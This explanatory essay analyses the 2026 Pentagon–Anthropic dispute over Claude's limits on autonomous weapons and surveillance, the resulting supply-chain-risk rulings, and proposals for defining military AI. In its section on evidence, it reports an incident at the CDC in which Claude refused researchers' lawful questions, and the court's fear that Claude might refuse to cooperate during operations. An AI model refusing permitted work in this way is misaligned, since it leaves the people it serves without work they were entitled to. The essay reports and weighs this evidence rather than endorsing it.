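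In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

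Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and ordered military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

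Anthropic said it set the weapons limit because Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

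The Pentagon held that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That argument has some force, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but not a software company. Michael also said that at a meeting in December Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander under missile attack could wait for that call. But this objection applies only to that procedure, and the two sides could have written exceptions, such as one for missile defence, into the contract beforehand.

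### Where the case stands

Two courts have reached different results because Hegseth used two laws. The first covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. In August, Judge Lin found that the government had used it to punish Anthropic for public criticism. She permanently blocked the designation under that law but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

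On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority did not require a hostile motive because the act covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge thought this law also required one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

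On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. For now the second designation stands, so the Pentagon can still order its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it.

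### What a ban on autonomous weapons leaves open

People have described the disputed limit in several ways. The title of the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) mentions autonomous weapons but not surveillance or language models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* refers to "fully autonomous weapons". The appeals judges wrote "lethal autonomous warfare" in their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces.

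The differences matter in borderline cases. Directive 3000.09 puts operator-supervised weapons in a separate category, and a lawyer could argue that they are not "fully" autonomous, even though they pick the target and fire. "Warfare" is even vaguer because it could mean a single shot or a whole campaign.

However the parties word it, a ban of this kind applies to very little of what a language model does for an armed force:

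| What the language model does | Who decides on the attack | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises intercepted messages | Officers, later | No |
| Drafts a campaign plan | The officers who approve it | No |
| Proposes and ranks targets | An officer who approves each one | No |
| Turns a spoken order into instructions for drones | Whoever, or whatever, picks the targets | Unclear |
| Writes code for a drone that picks its own targets | The drone, after the model has finished its work | Unclear |
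| Picks a target and orders a weapon to fire | The model | Yes |

The third row matters most. If an officer approves a strike in a few seconds because the software ranked it first, a person has still made the decision, so the ban does not apply. Even if Claude had proposed the target, the strike on the school in Minab would not have breached the ban as long as a person approved it.

Anthropic deliberately left much of this work open, since its policy expressly allowed intelligence analysis. The confusion between language models and weapons therefore comes from readers who take the ban on autonomous weapons to mean that Anthropic kept Claude out of killing, not from the contract itself. Anthropic's reason for the ban also applies to uses the ban allows. If Claude makes mistakes too often to choose targets alone, it may also make them too often to propose targets to an officer who has little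 time to check each one. Anthropic could reply that the officer at least has a chance to catch the error, but how much that helps depends on the officer's time and evidence, which the term "autonomous weapon" doesn't cover.

A more exact clause could have dealt with this, for example by requiring an officer to check every target Claude proposed against a source other than Claude's summary. The Pentagon would probably have disliked that even more, because it objected to a supplier setting limits at all. Clearer wording would have shown the public what the two sides were arguing about, but it would not have settled who decides. Still, Michael wrote his 4 March email after seeing new contract language, which is a reason not to dismiss drafting altogether.

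By November the public account of the limits had broadened. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of commentary on a television interview, quotes Michael as saying that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Judge Lin's order describes only two remaining limits for the Pentagon. Michael may have meant the stricter commercial policy, which a contractor that bought Claude off the shelf might have accepted. If so, viewers had no way to tell that he was describing terms for different customers.

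### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says it accepted use for all lawful purposes, but that under the contract its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It says the contract also keeps the models in the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software. According to Judge Lin's order, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked to the press.

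Anthropic's clause barred a use outright, while OpenAI's takes its limit from existing rules. One of those rules, Directive 3000.09, regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, so the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's wording without giving up anything its own rules allowed.

Cloud-only deployment is a technical limit on where a model runs, which makes it easier to verify than a promise about use. It keeps a model off a small drone that has lost its radio link. But it does not restrict intelligence analysis, planning or target nomination, which take place on servers anyway. It does not entirely exclude autonomous weapons either, because a model in a data centre can send orders to any weapon that still has a connection. A cloud-only commitment should therefore not be read as a rule about the model's part in choosing targets.

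### Evidence from a different version of Claude

The appeals court based its ruling partly on an inference from one system to another. According to Steptoe, the judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency.

This appears to be the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in more detail. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that detect harmful requests as they come in and can intervene. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, whose monitoring software only records risk scores and can't affect the model's answers. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, and nobody at the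 CDC appears to have thought the refusals were malicious.

The incident at a public health agency is good evidence about Claude Gov only if both versions share whatever caused the refusals. Claude Gov did not have the commercial safeguards, but if training caused the refusals, it might well share that cause. Mondaq reports that the majority relied on training to explain how Claude could constrain operations. That is a cause both versions could share, but the incident doesn't show that training caused the refusals. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that mimic real work, and could have counted how often Claude Gov refused lawful military requests, which would have been much better evidence.

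The judges also cited a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The record before Judge Lin contained only a question that an unnamed executive had asked a software supplier, and it didn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

A third disagreement is about what kind of product a language model is. Michael's memo warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable it during a war. In court the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed Claude Gov. The appeals judges still found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge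 Lin had found that nobody can update Claude like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon tests it before use. A replacement could still behave differently from the old model, so the judges' worry has some basis. But that risk calls for testing each replacement rather than the constant monitoring needed when a supplier can change software overnight.

The ruling may affect other companies. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no developer could promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to such a designation, MeriTalk reports. That would give developers a reason to drop safeguards, but nobody has yet shown that another developer has done so because of the case. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the law may be changing from a tool against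 hostile suppliers into one that can also be used against American companies whose restrictions hinder the military.

### The gap between weapons rules and frontier-model rules

The Geneva talks deal with autonomous weapons, while rules for frontier models mostly address malicious use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks have concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by independent experts with the support of about 30 governments, assesses general-purpose AI. Its chapters on malicious use cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, criminal content and manipulation.

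A language model that proposes targets to an authorised officer is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer decides. Using it this way is not misuse in the usual sense either, because the customer is a government acting within its contract. A company could pass every test in its safety framework without measuring how often its model recommends striking a building that has become a school.

The EU's AI Act widens the gap by excluding AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legal basis for the exclusion is that member states remain responsible for their own national security. The Act does apply if someone later uses a military system for civilian work, and a company that sells a powerful general-purpose model in Europe still has duties for the model itself. The EU's code of practice for such models names four risks that providers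 must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A European army that adapted a commercial model for targeting would therefore be using a product that its maker had assessed for other dangers.

One explanation for the gap is that different people wrote the rules. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that defence officials led the first efforts to regulate military AI with little input from scientists, and that AI researchers have been largely isolated from the discussion since. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, also described the separation between the research communities in The Verge in May 2026.

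The separation is not complete. Anthropic's photograph and drone tests dealt with conventional weapons, which its framework had not emphasised, but they did not measure the quality of a model's advice to an officer with a legitimate account. Armed forces test software before they approve it, and some of those tests may measure this in secret, but outsiders could not check the results.

### The proposal to name the system

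Wood and colleagues offer the most direct remedy in their title, *Stop Saying "AI"*. They survey military systems roughly in order of distance from the fighting, starting with decision support, which they divide into intelligence processing and target nomination. They then cover weapons, including those that need software only for the last stretch of an attack, those that act alone throughout and those that work in swarms. After weapons, they discuss maintenance and logistics, mission support and new tactics, and finally office work.

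They describe separate problems for each kind, and so doubt that criticisms of one apply to another. Two products in their section on intelligence show why. Clearview AI sells facial recognition and claims to have collected 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Its legality is uncertain because it scraped these images from the internet. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite pictures, radar, ship-tracking signals and text, and alerts users when the data meet conditions they have set. An objection to scraping faces may be decisive against the first product and irrelevant to much of the second, let alone to a program that predicts when a truck engine will fail.

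Other criticisms do transfer. The survey cites research from 1989 onwards on how people rely on software badly, and that research covers decision support with or without machine learning. Wood and colleagues' claim that critiques "will not always transfer" is therefore the stronger position, because it is modest enough to allow that problems in different systems may share a cause.

In their February 2026 preprint, Wood and colleagues wrote that "at no point should we" discuss, criticise or try to regulate AI as such. The journal version, published in May, says that "in general we should not". They now accept that law and governance may need a broad term to set the scope of a rule, and may even benefit from one, but they want writers to drop it when they discuss a particular system, use or problem. The change followed peer review and may have resulted from it. It improves the paper, because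 the first version would have ruled out a General Assembly resolution on military AI and the paper's own survey of the subject.

The later version also calls for writers to name the system's role in a decision ("advisory vs. recommendatory vs. executory"). In targeting, a model that summarised the evidence about a building would be advisory, one that proposed the building as a target would be recommendatory, and one that ordered the strike would be executory. These terms would have made the argument over Claude much clearer, because Anthropic's ban applied only to the executory role.

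Even people who recommend precise terms find AI hard to define. Wood and colleagues use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition, which includes a system's ability to learn from data and improve its own behaviour. The Phalanx gun does neither, so it would not count as AI. Read strictly, a delivered copy of Claude might not count either, because it stays fixed after training. The definition works only if learning during development counts.

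The survey could also mislead someone who assumed that all large language models were one kind of system with the same faults. Its account of decision support presents them mainly as tools that write briefings, draft reports and answer questions. Sorting systems by use avoids part of the problem, because the same model can appear under several headings. But two language models doing the same job can differ greatly, as GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base did in the crisis simulations, and so can one model given two different prompts. Even "Claude" was too vague for the appeals court's purposes, because the name covered one version that could block a request and another that couldn't. A useful description gives the model's version, its instructions, the data and tools it can reach, and what a person does with its answer.

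### A definition based on behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, AI researchers and security scholars from Harvard and the US Army War College, propose a legal category instead. They want stricter oversight for what they call AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems. To qualify, a system must meet two criteria. First, it needs machine learning to function and has the risks that come with machine learning, such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, a function that uses machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with some degree of autonomy. The system can qualify even if a person oversees it.

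They object to older definitions that depend on thresholds such as "full autonomy" or superhuman learning. One influential definition covers only weapons that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention, which leaves out nearly everything that armies use. Their criteria sort familiar cases quite differently from the draft definition in Geneva:

| System | Geneva draft | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
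|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Covered, unless states exclude it | Not covered |
| Loitering munition that finds tanks with an image classifier | Covered | Covered |
| Language model that ranks targets for an officer | Not covered | Covered |
| Language model that schedules repairs | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drone with hand-written or model-written tracking code, following a vehicle that an operator marked | Not covered | Not covered |

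The third row is the proposal's main advantage because it closes the gap in Anthropic's ban. The examples include Defense Llama, a language model that Scale AI adapted for military work, and ChatBIT, a Chinese military language model. Few other definitions of AI weapons would apply the same scrutiny to such a model and an attack drone but exclude a gun from 1980.

The name is misleading, however, because a program that advises an officer and can't fire anything is not a weapon, and many readers would not call it autonomous. Diplomats who have spent a decade defining "lethal autonomous weapon systems" would also have to deal with a longer name that covers some of the same machines as well as some chatbots. "AI used in decisions about lethal force" would describe the category better.

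The first criterion also depends on how engineers built the system, so it is less about behaviour than the proposal implies. A drone whose tracking code was written by a frontier model would not meet it if the finished code contained no machine learning, though its mistakes might kill just as many people. The list of examples is looser than the criteria because it includes systems with "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", which could cover a remote-controlled drone that meets neither criterion. A government would have to check each example against both criteria before adopting the definition.

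Some cases would stay difficult under any wording. Suppose a language model summarises 200 reports about a bridge and leaves out the one that mentions refugees. The model hasn't advised on whether to attack, but an officer who reads only the summary may decide differently because of the omission. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could plausibly count this as contributing to a decision on lethal force. The same reasoning might also cover translation programs and search engines, which would make the category almost as broad as "military AI".

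### Rules for any technology, and the case for the umbrella term

Governments can also write rules that don't mention AI. The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever tool they use to find it. A stricter version could require staff to recheck every building on a target list within a fixed period. Such a rule might have prevented the attack in Minab, and applying it wouldn't require knowing whether a database, a detector or a chatbot had put the school on the list. It would also still apply if the technology changed, whereas a rule written for expert systems in 1985 would not have covered neural networks.

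But a rule that covers every technology gives little guidance on how to comply. The dispute in Geneva over simulations suggests that the right test depends on the weapon. A ministry that ordered only "realistic testing" would let each builder decide what that meant.

The umbrella term is useful for setting duties that make sense for every kind of AI and for few other products. An army could require an inventory of all its AI systems, with a named officer responsible for each, a record of every version and a duty to report failures. If it instead wrote a separate rule for each combination of the five kinds of system in this reference and the three roles in a decision, it would need 15 rules, and these still wouldn't cover repairs, translation or drone swarms. Suppliers would also have an incentive to claim that their product belonged in the category with the easiest rule.

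Combined systems such as Maven strengthen the case for a term that covers the whole system. Testing each part separately would miss errors that arise between them, for instance when a language model leaves a detector's low confidence score out of its summary and an officer treats an uncertain identification as fact. Naming only the parts would make such errors harder to see. Someone has to be responsible for the whole system, and "AI-enabled targeting system" is a reasonable name for it.

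Wood and colleagues quote the security scholar Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity. The comparison supports both specific and general rules. Kettles and power lines have different safety standards, but countries also have general electrical safety laws, because a bad connection is dangerous in either. Military AI could be regulated in a similar way, with a broad law that assigns responsibility and requires testing, and technical annexes that define the test for each job. Officials could then revise an annex when the software changed, without renegotiating the law.

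Under this arrangement, someone would still have to decide which annex applies. If a company replaced a tank detector with a frontier model, the detector's annex should still apply to finding tanks, because the job and the acceptable errors are the same. The new model might also answer questions, write code or propose attacks, and each of those uses would need its own approval. A contract for "AI services" for any lawful use, like the one the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, doesn't specify any of these uses.
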